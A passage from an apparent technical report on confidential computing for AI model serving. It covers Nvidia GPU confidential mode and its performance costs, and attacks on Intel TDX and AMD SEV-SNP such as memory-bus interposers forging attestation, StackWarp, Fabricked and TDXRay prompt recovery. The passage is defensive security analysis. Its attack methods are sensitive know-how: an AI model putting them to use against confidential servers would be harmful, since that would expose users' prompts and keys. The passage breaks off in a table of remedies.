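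To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned values and 80.25% returned errors. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned errors, but 1,042 fields (0.02%) still returned values. Nvidia leaves some registers open so that administrators can manage the card, but does not document what most of them do. The scan shows that the firewall hides nearly all the fields, but not whether the rest are harmless. The researchers ask Nvidia to explain what each of these is for.

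They then traced six paths by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Data path | What it carries | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Management requests from the driver | Contents encrypted, queue metadata in plaintext |
| Transfers through the GPU System Processor | Reads and writes of protected memory | Contents encrypted, timing varies with size |
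| Memory faults | Records of invalid memory accesses | Records encrypted, host can see when one arrives |
| Unified memory | Operations that manage memory shared by CPU and GPU | Working channels encrypted, parts of the setup channel exposed |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase freed GPU memory | Orders signed but readable, completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts and GPU programs | Closed source, protection unknown |

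The command path had the clearest leak. The driver encrypts each command's contents but leaves the header and the queue's read and write pointers in plaintext. The header includes the number of parts in the command, which can reveal the command's type. An attacker first has to find the queue among gigabytes of memory. This is easy because the queue's address table begins with its own address, so the attacker can check each page of memory for one that starts with its own address. The attacker could then change the pointers to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, but could not forge their contents.

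The researchers found the timing signal in 4,394 memory transfers recorded over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of that time was fixed overhead for the request. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones. The researchers did not recover any secret this way and describe the timing difference as a potential side channel.

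SEC2 can decrypt messages but cannot encrypt them, which leaves some signals in the scrubbing path unprotected. A host could tamper with the signal SEC2 sends when it finishes erasing memory. The setup channel for unified memory has a similar weakness. A host could point SEC2 to different instructions, but SEC2 should reject them because they would lack a valid signature.

Gu and colleagues propose encrypting the command queues' metadata and the exposed parts of the setup channel. The GPU System Processor could hide the timing signal by taking the same time over every request or by adding random delays. The team reported all its findings to Nvidia.

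None of these leaks exposes a weight or a prompt. Weights and prompts travel by the CUDA path, which the researchers could not judge because Nvidia keeps that software closed. They saw it fetch session keys and call encryption functions, but could only reason about what it should encrypt. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) later used a probe to count calls to the decryption function while copying 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU. The probe counted 17,505 calls, covering 8.44 gibibytes. This suggests that the software encrypts bulk data in full, but does not show how it protects smaller items, such as the settings that accompany each GPU program.

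### Links between GPUs

Large models do not fit on one GPU, so a server splits them across several. These GPUs exchange partial results over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, usually through switch chips called NVSwitches. The first confidential software for Hopper supported only one GPU per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server along with their switches. It encrypts the traffic over PCIe but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext for speed, according to Gu and colleagues. No other customer shares these links, but anyone who tapped them could read the data.

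The next generation, Blackwell, has encryption circuits in NVLink itself, but customers could not use them at first. Nvidia's release notes for its 580 driver list only single-GPU confidential mode for Blackwell. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user of the later 590 driver reports a working system with eight B200 GPUs.

Verma and Drean (2026) point out in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that encrypting the links also takes the NVSwitch out of the trusted computing base. On Hopper, the switch handles plaintext and can add up results from several GPUs as they pass through. On Blackwell in confidential mode, it can only forward ciphertext, which is safer but slower because the GPUs have to do the adding.

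Blackwell servers can also divide their GPUs among several confidential customers. Yin and Wang tested a server with eight B300 GPUs, which can form groups of one, two, four or eight. They ran two customers' virtual machines at once, each with two GPUs, and each machine could see only its own pair. Data moved between the GPUs in a pair at 510 gigabytes per second. This arrangement depends on Fabric Manager, a program that runs on the host and sets the routes through the switches. According to *The Serialized Bridge*, a customer can verify the GPUs and the state of the links but not Fabric Manager or its routing tables. A customer with a single GPU does not depend on the host in this way.

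Nvidia says that on Rubin, its newest generation, the protected area can cover a full Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, including its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. Nvidia also offers "confidential bare metal", in which an AI company controls dedicated machines on someone else's premises without having to trust the owner of the premises. Gu and colleagues' findings do not extend to these systems, because their test machine supported only one confidential GPU at a time.

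### Where the time goes

Calculations on the GPU run at almost full speed in confidential mode because data already in the protected region needs no decryption. Yin and Wang found that a B300 ran large matrix multiplications, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8% of its normal speed. Asad and Grunseid found no increase in energy use, and confidential mode reserved only 700 megabytes of a B200's roughly 183 gigabytes of memory.

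The slowdown comes from moving data and commands. A single program could copy data to the B300 at 55.5 gigabytes per second in normal mode and 11.3 in confidential mode. In confidential mode, the CPU has to encrypt the data in software, and Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core at a time does this for each GPU. Adding threads did not help, and copies to the GPU were about half as fast with 16 threads as with one.

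Generating text involves little copying, since each token (a word or word fragment) takes up only a few bytes. But the CPU must send the GPU a command to start each operation, and a single token can take hundreds of commands. On one B200, submitting a command took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode.

The third source of overhead is the loss of overlap between copying and computation. An inference server normally copies each finished token back to the CPU in the background while it prepares the next step. Under confidential computing, the program has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid saw this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, on a B200 handling 64 requests at once. GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%, and throughput fell by 39%.

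### A formula for the cost

Asad and Grunseid divide the cost into two parts: a fixed amount for each host operation, and an amount for each byte sent between GPUs. As a formula, for one step in which the server generates a token for every request in a batch:

extra time ≈ (host operations × extra time per operation) + (bytes between GPUs × extra time per byte)

The first part is a fixed delay per step, regardless of how many requests share the step. A larger batch gives the GPU more to calculate, so the step takes longer and the delay becomes a smaller share of it. The second part grows with the batch because more requests produce more data to exchange, but it slows the server only to the extent that the GPUs have to wait for the exchange.

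In a published test, Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM on one B200, with eight requests in the batch. The test shows only the first part, because the second part is zero with a single GPU.

- In normal mode the server produced 1,772 tokens per second, or eight tokens every 4.51 milliseconds.
- Each step needed about 185 submissions, and each took 15.7 − 3.45 = 12.25 microseconds longer in confidential mode.
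- The formula gives 185 × 12.25 microseconds = 2.27 milliseconds of extra time.
- The predicted step is therefore 4.51 + 2.27 = 6.78 milliseconds.

The measured step took 6.79 milliseconds, which gave 1,179 tokens per second, a third fewer than in normal mode. The agreement is partly circular, because the paper also uses the measured gap to calculate the figure of 185. If a larger batch lengthened the normal step to 15 milliseconds, the same extra 2.27 milliseconds would add only 15%.

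The formula also suggests that the CPU can reduce the slowdown by submitting work less often. A CUDA graph records a sequence of GPU operations so that the CPU can start them all with one command. In a synthetic test with about 181 operations per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the CPU submitted the operations individually, but only 1.04 times as long when the whole step was in one graph. Real servers fall between these results because vLLM, for example, breaks its graph at every attention layer of the model.

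Researchers disagree about which host operation causes the slowdown. Yin and Wang also studied vLLM, using a larger model and 128 requests on a B300, and concluded that submissions did not explain it. *The Serialized Bridge* traces 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost in their test to 1,138 small copies, each of which set up new memory and took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32. Verma and Drean's tests on the same type of GPU support Asad and Grunseid's explanation. Starting an operation took 3.5 times as long in confidential mode, and running without CUDA graphs made the loss much worse. The models and loads differed, so each explanation may be right for its own case. Either delay fits the first part of the formula, but an engineer needs to know which one is present to remove it.

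The second part depends on how the server splits the model. In a test of combining results across four B200s, encryption reduced the speed from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which adds about one millisecond per gigabyte (6.4 instead of 5.4). Asad and Grunseid give this loss as 10%, but their figures come to 16%.

Each exchange between GPUs also takes extra time beyond the delay per byte. Verma and Drean found that this added roughly 10 to 15 microseconds to every exchange on Blackwell, even when the message was small. Encryption cannot be the cause, because the delay was almost the same on Hopper, which does not encrypt these links. They attribute the delay to Nvidia's closed firmware. A model that makes many small exchanges would therefore slow down more than the formula predicts.

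### Measured losses

Several groups published benchmarks in 2026, and most have a commercial interest in the results. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, Yin and Wang for Phala, and Verma and Drean for Tinfoil, all of which offer confidential computing services. Nvidia published its own figures in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Wang, Waqas and Smith, who wrote *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), work for Anonym, part of Mozilla. The table gives each loss as a share of throughput in normal mode. All the tests used TDX.

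| Hardware | Model and load | Software | Throughput loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 requests at once | SGLang as shipped | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1–32 requests | SGLang, patched | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests | SGLang, patched | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests | SGLang, patched | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
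| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4–256 requests | SGLang, patched | 1.0–7.5% | Nvidia |
| 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests | vLLM, default settings | 21% | *The Serialized Bridge* |
| 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6, 1–32 requests | vLLM, unpatched | 30–48% | Verma and Drean |
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | not stated | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | not stated | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |

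On the B200, how much capacity a server loses to confidential computing depends mostly on its software. Asad and Grunseid put the loss at about 1–3% for a well-configured server and 30–40% for one with default settings. The most important patch moves the copying of finished tokens to a separate thread, so the main program no longer waits for it. An unmodified model will run, in line with Nvidia's advertising that confidential computing needs no code changes, but a customer who also leaves the inference server unmodified may lose a third of its capacity.

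One simple fix is to turn off vLLM's background scheduling, which takes a single setting. In the Qwen3.6-27B test, this raised throughput in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 in normal mode. The scheduling normally saves time by overlapping tasks, but in confidential mode the copies cannot overlap, so arranging them only adds overhead.

The low figures also depend on the workload. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, the loss was 14.4% when answers were 256 tokens long and 1.1% when they were 2,048 tokens long. The GPUs exchange most of their data while they process the prompt, and a long answer spreads the resulting overhead over more tokens. The loss for an assistant that reads whole contracts and replies in one sentence would be toward the high end of this range. Single measurements in this series varied by about two percentage points, so the trend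 is more reliable than any one value.

Nvidia's claim of "up to 98%" of normal performance also applies to favourable conditions. Nvidia itself reported performance losses of 2.0% to 7.5% with prompts of 1,024 tokens, and 1.0% to 3.6% with prompts of 8,192 tokens.

Confidential mode slows a lightly used server most in relative terms, because the fixed overhead is spread over little work. With one short request at a time, Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s took more than twice as long per token in confidential mode. Verma and Drean also found that speculative decoding, in which the server predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them, roughly tripled the performance loss on a single GPU. The technique adds exchanges between the CPU and GPU, so an operator should test whether it still saves time in confidential mode.

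Wang and colleagues divide the drop in throughput by the confidential throughput instead of the normal one, so their two H100 losses, 17.7% and 21.1%, are higher than those in the table. The time to the first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for the larger Qwen model.

Wang and colleagues also found that confidential mode can cause long waits under heavy load, which the average loss doesn't show. As they added simultaneous requests, the confidential server running the Qwen model reached its limit at about 32, while the normal one kept improving until about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode. The gap is mostly due to a queue forming earlier on the confidential server, but users would still notice it. They suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point and then testing with real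 traffic.

Schambach and colleagues report higher overheads for the small model Llama-3.1-8B on the H200, from 62.8% with single requests down to 35.0% with batches of 64. They do not give a formula for these percentages, but the delay between tokens rose by 35.2–73.9% in the same tests, which fits a throughput loss of about 26–39% better than one of 35–63%. They used an early 2025 version of Nvidia's inference software, so newer versions might have lower overheads.

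The relative loss can be larger on faster GPUs. Yin and Wang saw the same software lose about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a less powerful Blackwell card, and about 26% on a B300. The faster chip shortens the calculations, but the copies and commands do not speed up as much.

### Training and loading models

Data exchange between GPUs takes up more of the time in training than in inference, and patches to an inference server do not help with that. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 11–13% longer in confidential mode with 16-bit numbers or a tuned setup. Steps took 24% longer for a dense model using an 8-bit format, because the calculations were shorter and the exchanges made up more of each step.

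Verma and Drean measured larger throughput losses with other training software. Retraining all of a model's weights reduced throughput by 18.0% for Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s and by 21.0% for Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the losses were 32.3% and 29.7%, respectively. LoRA requires less arithmetic but still needs most of the same coordination at each step.

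Loading a model is the other slow operation, since all the weights have to cross the encrypted link. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59-gibibyte model, onto a B300 with vLLM's default method. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing eight connections to the GPU in advance and copying through all of them at once. This would help a lot if a company starts extra servers when demand rises or switches often between models, but would make little difference if it loads a model once and leaves it running.

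Confidential mode also removes some of the tools engineers use to find such delays. Nvidia disables detailed profiling and some timers on the GPU because precise timings could leak information about the protected data. Engineers therefore have to measure from the CPU side, and software that times GPU routines to pick the fastest needs a different clock.

### Direct access to protected memory

The staging buffers are needed because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. A newer set of standards, including the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), would let it do so. The virtual machine would first attest the GPU and accept it as trusted, and hardware at both ends of the PCIe link would then encrypt everything that crosses it. Data would no longer have to be copied through shared memory, and this would eliminate much of the software encryption. It should also reduce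 the leaks that Gu and colleagues found, many of which arose because separate pieces of older software each had to protect their own messages.

Direct access needs support from the CPU, the GPU and the operating system. Intel and AMD have published designs for it. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication. But according to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for Nvidia's 590 driver still list staging buffers as the only method on both Hopper and Blackwell.

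## Attacks on confidential virtual machines

Between September 2025 and November 2026, academic teams published attacks on confidential virtual machines running on Intel and AMD processors. Most assume that the attacker already controls the host, a threat that Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are designed to protect against. Some also need a device wired to the server's memory. Others need only the host's software, or its normal ability to see which memory a virtual machine is using.

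### Reading encrypted memory with an interposer

An interposer on the memory bus, the wires between a processor and its memory modules, can record the ciphertext that crosses it. Earlier research put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, and services that relied on secure hardware often argued that such attacks were practical only in a laboratory.

The equipment for these attacks became much cheaper in 2025. WireTap, an attack on Intel's SGX enclaves, needed about $1,000 of equipment, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test instruments. It worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They spent less than $1,000 on second-hand equipment and assembled it with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

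Both attacks rely on deterministic encryption, which lets an observer recognise repeated values. Intel describes the method in *TEE.fail* (2025) as building a dictionary that maps ciphertext to plaintext.

Chuang and colleagues used such a dictionary to recover a signing key. Each ECDSA signature on a TDX report requires a random number k that the signer uses once and keeps secret. The signing program multiplies a public point on an elliptic curve by k. To save time, it first stores a table of small multiples of the point, then splits k into short groups of bits and looks up one entry per group. With two-bit groups, the table has four entries, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. If k begins 10 01 11, the program reads the third entry, then the second, then the fourth.

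An observer on the bus sees the program write four ciphertexts in a known order as it fills the table. Each later read returns one of the four, so the observer learns two bits of k from it without decrypting anything. With the whole of k, ordinary algebra gives the private key. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n

Here z is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Rearranging gives

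d = r⁻¹(sk − z) mod n

and k is the only secret on the right-hand side. A single signing operation was therefore enough.

The recovered key belonged to the Intel enclave that certifies the quoting enclave, the program that signs reports. Chuang and colleagues used it to certify their own signing key, which let them sign any TDX or SGX report on any computer, without using a TEE. The server they took the key from had all of Intel's updates and counted as fully trusted.

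The result on AMD's Zen 5 server chips was narrower. The chips' ciphertext hiding option stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it did not help because an interposer doesn't go through the hypervisor. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's code takes the standard precaution of running in constant time, so its timing doesn't depend on the key, but its ciphertexts still repeated.

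### A GPU report from another computer

Nvidia's attestation report proves that a GPU is genuine, but not which computer it is in, so software in the confidential virtual machine has to check the GPU attached to it. The customer trusts this software because the CPU's report identifies it. If an attacker can forge the CPU's report, the customer no longer knows what software checked the GPU.

Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running containers under TDX, by presenting an attestation report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. Two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

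The same method would work against the law firms' assistant. The key broker would receive a TDX report with the expected measurements and a valid GPU report, and would send the model key to an ordinary computer. The attacker could take the signing key from any vulnerable Intel server that the broker's policy accepts, including one they had bought, so they would not have to touch the server that runs the assistant.

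### Altering memory with an interposer

WireTap and TEE.fail only read traffic on the memory bus, but Battering RAM, another 2025 attack on DDR4 systems, uses an interposer costing under $50 to make two addresses refer to the same memory cell. An attacker can then copy old or foreign ciphertext into a protected area. Processors check for such duplicate addresses at startup, but the interposer behaves normally until the check ends. According to Keysight, the attack gave full read and write access to SGX enclave memory and falsified attestation on SEV-SNP. KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university behind part of the work, warned that maintenance staff or a government agency could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

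DDR5 uses a different command format, which blocks the address trick. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another way to alter DDR5 memory. An interposer built from $159 of parts makes the memory module discard a write and hides the error from the processor. This is a form of replay, since the old ciphertext stays in place and still decrypts correctly. The encryption does not guarantee that data is current, a property researchers call freshness.

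On Intel TDX, dropping writes to memory was enough to break the isolation between virtual machines. Page tables map a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory, and Intel's trusted firmware clears each new table by writing empty entries. If the attacker drops those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker left there earlier. A virtual machine the attacker controls can then reach any physical address.

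De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode. The victim's settings are encrypted with a different key, so whatever the attacker writes there decrypts to random bits, and each attempt has a 50% chance of setting the debug switch. Once the switch is set, the host can read the victim's memory and then restore the original settings.

The researchers also gave their own rogue virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one. TDX signed the resulting report, so the forgery required no stolen key. An optional TDX mode with stronger integrity checks prevents the attack on the victim's settings but not the forged measurement. DDRop can also drop writes to SEV-SNP machines, but the researchers forged attestation only on TDX.

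### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat model

Intel said TEE.fail did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation for the same reason. Both companies had already described such attacks as out of scope in earlier technical papers.

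The reply may satisfy customers of a large, well-guarded cloud provider, but it is much less satisfactory for services that use TEEs so that users don't have to trust the operator. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, runs on TDX and handles millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. Secret, a blockchain system for private contracts, protects a master key with SGX enclaves on many machines. The researchers read one machine's private key from the memory bus and used it to get the master key, without needing Intel's attestation key.

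Many blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation report join, wherever their machine is, so excluding physical attacks from the threat model removes most of the protection these networks advertise.

The company that sells the assistant to the law firms rents its server from a cloud provider, so the provider can attach an interposer to the server but the company cannot. However, the company could extract a signing key from an Intel server that it owns, run the assistant on an unprotected machine and send the law firms a forged report. A law firm that wants protection from the company therefore has to check the machine's location as well as its software.

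Location checks, such as the data centre's second signature described earlier, are one remedy. Chuang and colleagues also suggest a list of individual processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel's certificate ties each attestation key to one machine, so a broker could reject reports from any machine not on the list. Several blockchain services are introducing both measures, but neither stops an insider who can open a listed machine.

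Randomised encryption would stop an observer from matching ciphertexts. Intel has indicated that a microcode update, which changes the processor's internal instructions, cannot alter the memory encryption engine, so this remedy needs new chips. Designers would also have to overcome the slowdown that led them to drop randomised encryption. Randomised encryption alone would not stop DDRop, which never needs to interpret the ciphertext, so a freshness check would also be needed.

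A customer can reach the wrong machine even when every signature is genuine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research into attested TLS led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. Attested TLS combines an attestation report with an encrypted connection. It checks the server's software but not its identity, so an attacker can divert a connection from the intended machine to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

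### Disturbing a running program

Someone who controls the host's software can attack a confidential virtual machine without opening the server. In StackWarp, which researchers at the German security centre CISPA disclosed in January 2026, a hypervisor causes controlled errors in a program running inside an AMD confidential virtual machine.

A running program uses an area of memory called the stack to store temporary values and return addresses, which are the locations where it continues after a function ends. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. AMD's processors have a circuit that speeds up changes to this pointer, and the CISPA team found an undocumented control bit that lets the hypervisor interfere with that circuit. An attacker who controls the hypervisor must also run code on the same processor core as the virtual machine at the same time, which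 hyperthreading allows. The attacker can then shift the pointer, which makes the program use the wrong data or continue at the wrong instruction.

SEV-SNP's access rules stop the hypervisor from writing to protected memory, but they do not guarantee that the processor runs the protected program correctly. Theobald (2026), in *StackWarp*, describes what the team achieved on this basis:

- recovering a 2,048-bit RSA private key from faulty signatures
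- logging in through OpenSSH, a remote access program, without the correct password
- skipping the password prompt of sudo, which grants administrator rights
- running their own code in the virtual machine's kernel

The attacker doesn't see decrypted memory until one of these steps gives them access. For the law firms' assistant, a cloud administrator could wait until the broker had released the model key, then log in and copy the weights, and the startup measurements would still match.

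StackWarp affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD rated it low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *New 'StackWarp' Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors*. An attack usually requires privileged control of the host. That would be a good reason for a low rating on an ordinary server, but it is a poor one on SEV-SNP, where the customer is paying for protection from someone with that control. Theobald's report advises that operators, besides installing AMD's patches, consider disabling hyperthreading for virtual machines that most need their programs to run correctly.

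### Misleading AMD's security processor

AMD's security processor sets up the reverse map table, SEV-SNP's record of who owns each page of memory. Two attacks presented at USENIX Security 2026 give the security processor false information about memory, so it protects the wrong memory or none.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacks the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. The network routes each request either to main memory or to a device. Because the routes depend on which devices are present, the motherboard's firmware sets some of them at startup. AMD treats this firmware as untrusted. To confirm that nothing verifies it, the researchers replaced one of its modules with their own code. The code ran, showing a short sequence on the motherboard's display, and SEV-SNP still switched on.

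Fabricked combines two flaws. The untrusted firmware had to tell the security processor to lock the routes, so a malicious version could leave them open. The fabric also applied its device rules before its memory rules, even to requests from the security processor that should have gone to memory. The researchers could therefore stop the security processor's writes from reaching memory. The reverse map table stayed uninitialised, but startup finished and reported success.

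The hypervisor could then read and change the memory of a confidential virtual machine. The researchers also turned on debugging in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation and forged an attestation report for a malicious one. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a 100% success rate.

*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reached a similar result without redirecting anything. Processor cores keep recent data in caches, and the hardware normally checks these for a newer copy before it answers a memory request. The hypervisor could switch off this check for the security processor by changing a register. The security processor then read outdated values, and data from a core's cache could later overwrite what it had written. Schlüter and Shinde used this to forge the record that holds a virtual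 machine's measurement and debug setting. They tested one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 processor, and AMD accepted the flaw as within SEV-SNP's scope.

Fabricked and Staleus both work because AMD's security processor depends on an interconnect that the host can configure. This lets the host influence what the security processor reads and writes, even though AMD treats the host as untrusted. Schlüter and Shinde classify both, along with a third attack called BreakFAST, as interconnect corruption attacks.

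A fourth attack became public in November 2026. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can redirect the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The ETH Zurich team used a graphics card because it believes the security processor checks its writes by reading them back, and a card can return the expected values. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts on a Zen 5 chip. AMD's fix for Fabricked does not cover this flaw. The series of successful attacks suggests that AMD needs to stop the host from influencing these paths at all, since separate patches have left other routes open.

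Intel's processors are harder to assess. Schlüter and colleagues began to examine how Intel checks its interconnect but stopped because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, whereas for AMD they had documentation and some open source code. Staleus cannot apply to TDX because TDX does not use a separate security processor as its root of trust, but outsiders have had little chance to look for an equivalent flaw.

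### Data left in the processor

A team from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed Skyfall in the same week as Mior. The attack reads data that a virtual machine leaves behind. To save time, an AMD processor uses a short hash of the address to guess where data is in its cache. Different addresses can share a hash, so the processor may briefly work with the wrong data before it checks the full address. This can leave traces that an attacker can measure. AMD had already issued protections against a related group of flaws, but *SKYFALL* describes gaps in them.

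When the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, part of the machine's saved state stays in the cache. The team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key this way. To get the key, they modified the test machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in its registers. An attacker could not modify a customer's kernel this way and would have to stop the machine at the right moment by other means. The team points to an existing technique for doing so.

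*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a search of TDX's trusted firmware for places where the processor might speculatively execute code past a safety check and expose private memory. The reviewers gave the source code to Google's Gemini model in parts because it would not all fit in the model's context. After filtering out false alarms, such as findings about memory that the host could already read, the reviewers had 16 candidates. Intel accepted five as new security problems, which led to three entries in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities.

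### Recovering prompts from memory accesses

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a host can learn what a user typed by watching which memory locations a confidential virtual machine uses, without reading or changing protected memory.

The leak comes from the tokenizer, which splits a prompt into tokens and converts each one into a number. It looks up the numbers in a hash map, where a public formula assigns each token to a short chain of entries. The tokenizer follows the chain until it finds a match. An attacker who can see which entries it visits can identify each token in turn and rebuild the prompt.

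TDX lets the host temporarily block a page of a virtual machine's memory. When the virtual machine next tries to use that page, it stops and the host can see which page it was. This alone narrows an access to 4 kilobytes at best, which is too coarse to identify an entry in the tokenizer's table. The host and the virtual machine also share the processor's caches, and effects such as timing reveal which 64-byte block the virtual machine used. TDXRay combines these signals into a trace of memory accesses. The attacker has to locate the table first, but it then stays in the same place until the program restarts.

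*OTRO* (2026), a later paper on preventing the leak, reports that the rebuilt prompts were on average more than 90% similar to the originals across model families. The tests included Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3. Hornetz and colleagues found that all three Intel server processors they tried were vulnerable. GPU confidential computing gives no protection, because tokenization happens on the CPU before the data reaches the GPU. If a lawyer uploads a contract to the assistant, the whole text passes through the tokenizer, and a malicious cloud provider could recover much of its wording.

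Intel excludes side channels of this kind from TDX's threat model. Intel's reply, *TDXRay* (2026), correctly notes that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. But this leaves the work to the developers of tokenizers and inference servers, who wrote this software mainly for speed.

One remedy is a lookup whose access pattern does not depend on the text. In the simplest version, the tokenizer reads the entire table for every token and keeps only the entry it needs. Llama 3.2's table has about 128,000 entries, so each lookup requires many reads. Hornetz and colleagues built a data-independent lookup for the full vocabulary and found the overhead acceptable, because running the model still took most of the time.

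*OTRO* uses square-root ORAM, a more efficient method. In its textbook form, the program secretly shuffles a table of N entries and keeps a small store of about √N recent entries. Each lookup reads the whole store and one entry from the shuffled table. If the wanted entry is already in the store, the program reads a dummy entry from the table, so the two cases look the same. For 128,000 entries, the store holds about 358. After that many lookups, the program must reshuffle the table, which takes time but hides any repetition.

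Hornetz and colleagues also suggest that the virtual machine watch for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses, which could reveal that the host is tracing it. Chip designers could remove part of the signal by labelling each cache entry with its encryption key, so that the host's accesses no longer conflict with the guest's.

Other parts of the server can leak tokens even if the tokenizer is protected. Some inference systems reduce computation by using only the parts of a model that matter for a given token. *SparSEEty* (2026) presents an attack that extracts tokens from such systems by observing which memory pages and disk blocks the virtual machine requests. These requests have to go through the host, so the attacker does not need noisy timing measurements.

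Memory access patterns reveal little about a model's weights, because a conventional inference server reads the weights in much the same order whatever their values. An attacker who wants the weights would do better to forge an attestation report or exploit debug mode.

Efforts to limit what the host can observe have had mixed results. The most detailed traces come from single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the virtual machine after every instruction. Version 1.5.06 of Intel's TDX firmware blocked all known ways of doing this. *TDXploit* then showed that an attacker could use their own virtual machine to work out the internal state of Intel's protection and predict what it would do. This made single-stepping more than 99.99% accurate, which is better than before Intel added the protection.

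An attack called PowerHooK extracts parts of encryption keys by measuring the power consumption of AMD processors. AMD noted in response that the attack on SEV-SNP needs access to the processor's power-reporting interface. AMD provides a setting to protect this interface.

### Measuring leakage before deployment

Intel and AMD leave it to software developers to defend against side channels, so developers need a way to find them. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues presented an open-source toolkit for this, SNPeek, at the NDSS security conference in 2026. It runs on ordinary SEV-SNP hardware, records what a malicious host could observe while a program runs, and uses statistics and machine learning to estimate how much those observations reveal.

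The researchers used SNPeek to test three kinds of privacy software: a database that should return a record without revealing which one the user requested, a system that finds the most common items in many people's data, and a platform that runs functions its users supply. They found previously unnoticed leaks, including a covert channel that carried 497 kilobits per second. A covert channel is a hidden path by which code inside the virtual machine can deliberately send data to the host.

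At that rate, a malicious library inside the assistant's virtual machine could send out a 256-bit model key in about half a millisecond. Sending the 14 gigabytes of weights in a seven-billion-weight model would take about two and a half days. Limits on network traffic would not stop either transfer, because the data would not cross the network. These figures are illustrative, since the tests did not include a language model server.

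The researchers used SNPeek to help choose fixes with low overhead, including differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what an observer can learn, and memory accesses that do not depend on secrets. A company could use the same approach to compare two versions of its inference server. A low estimate would mean that SNPeek's methods extract little from the program, though an attacker with a better method might extract more.

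### Patches, new chips and the machine's operator

The table gives the remedies for the main attacks. "Guest software" means the programs that the customer runs inside the protected virtual machine.

| Attack | Affected systems | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Patches for server chips since July 2025 |
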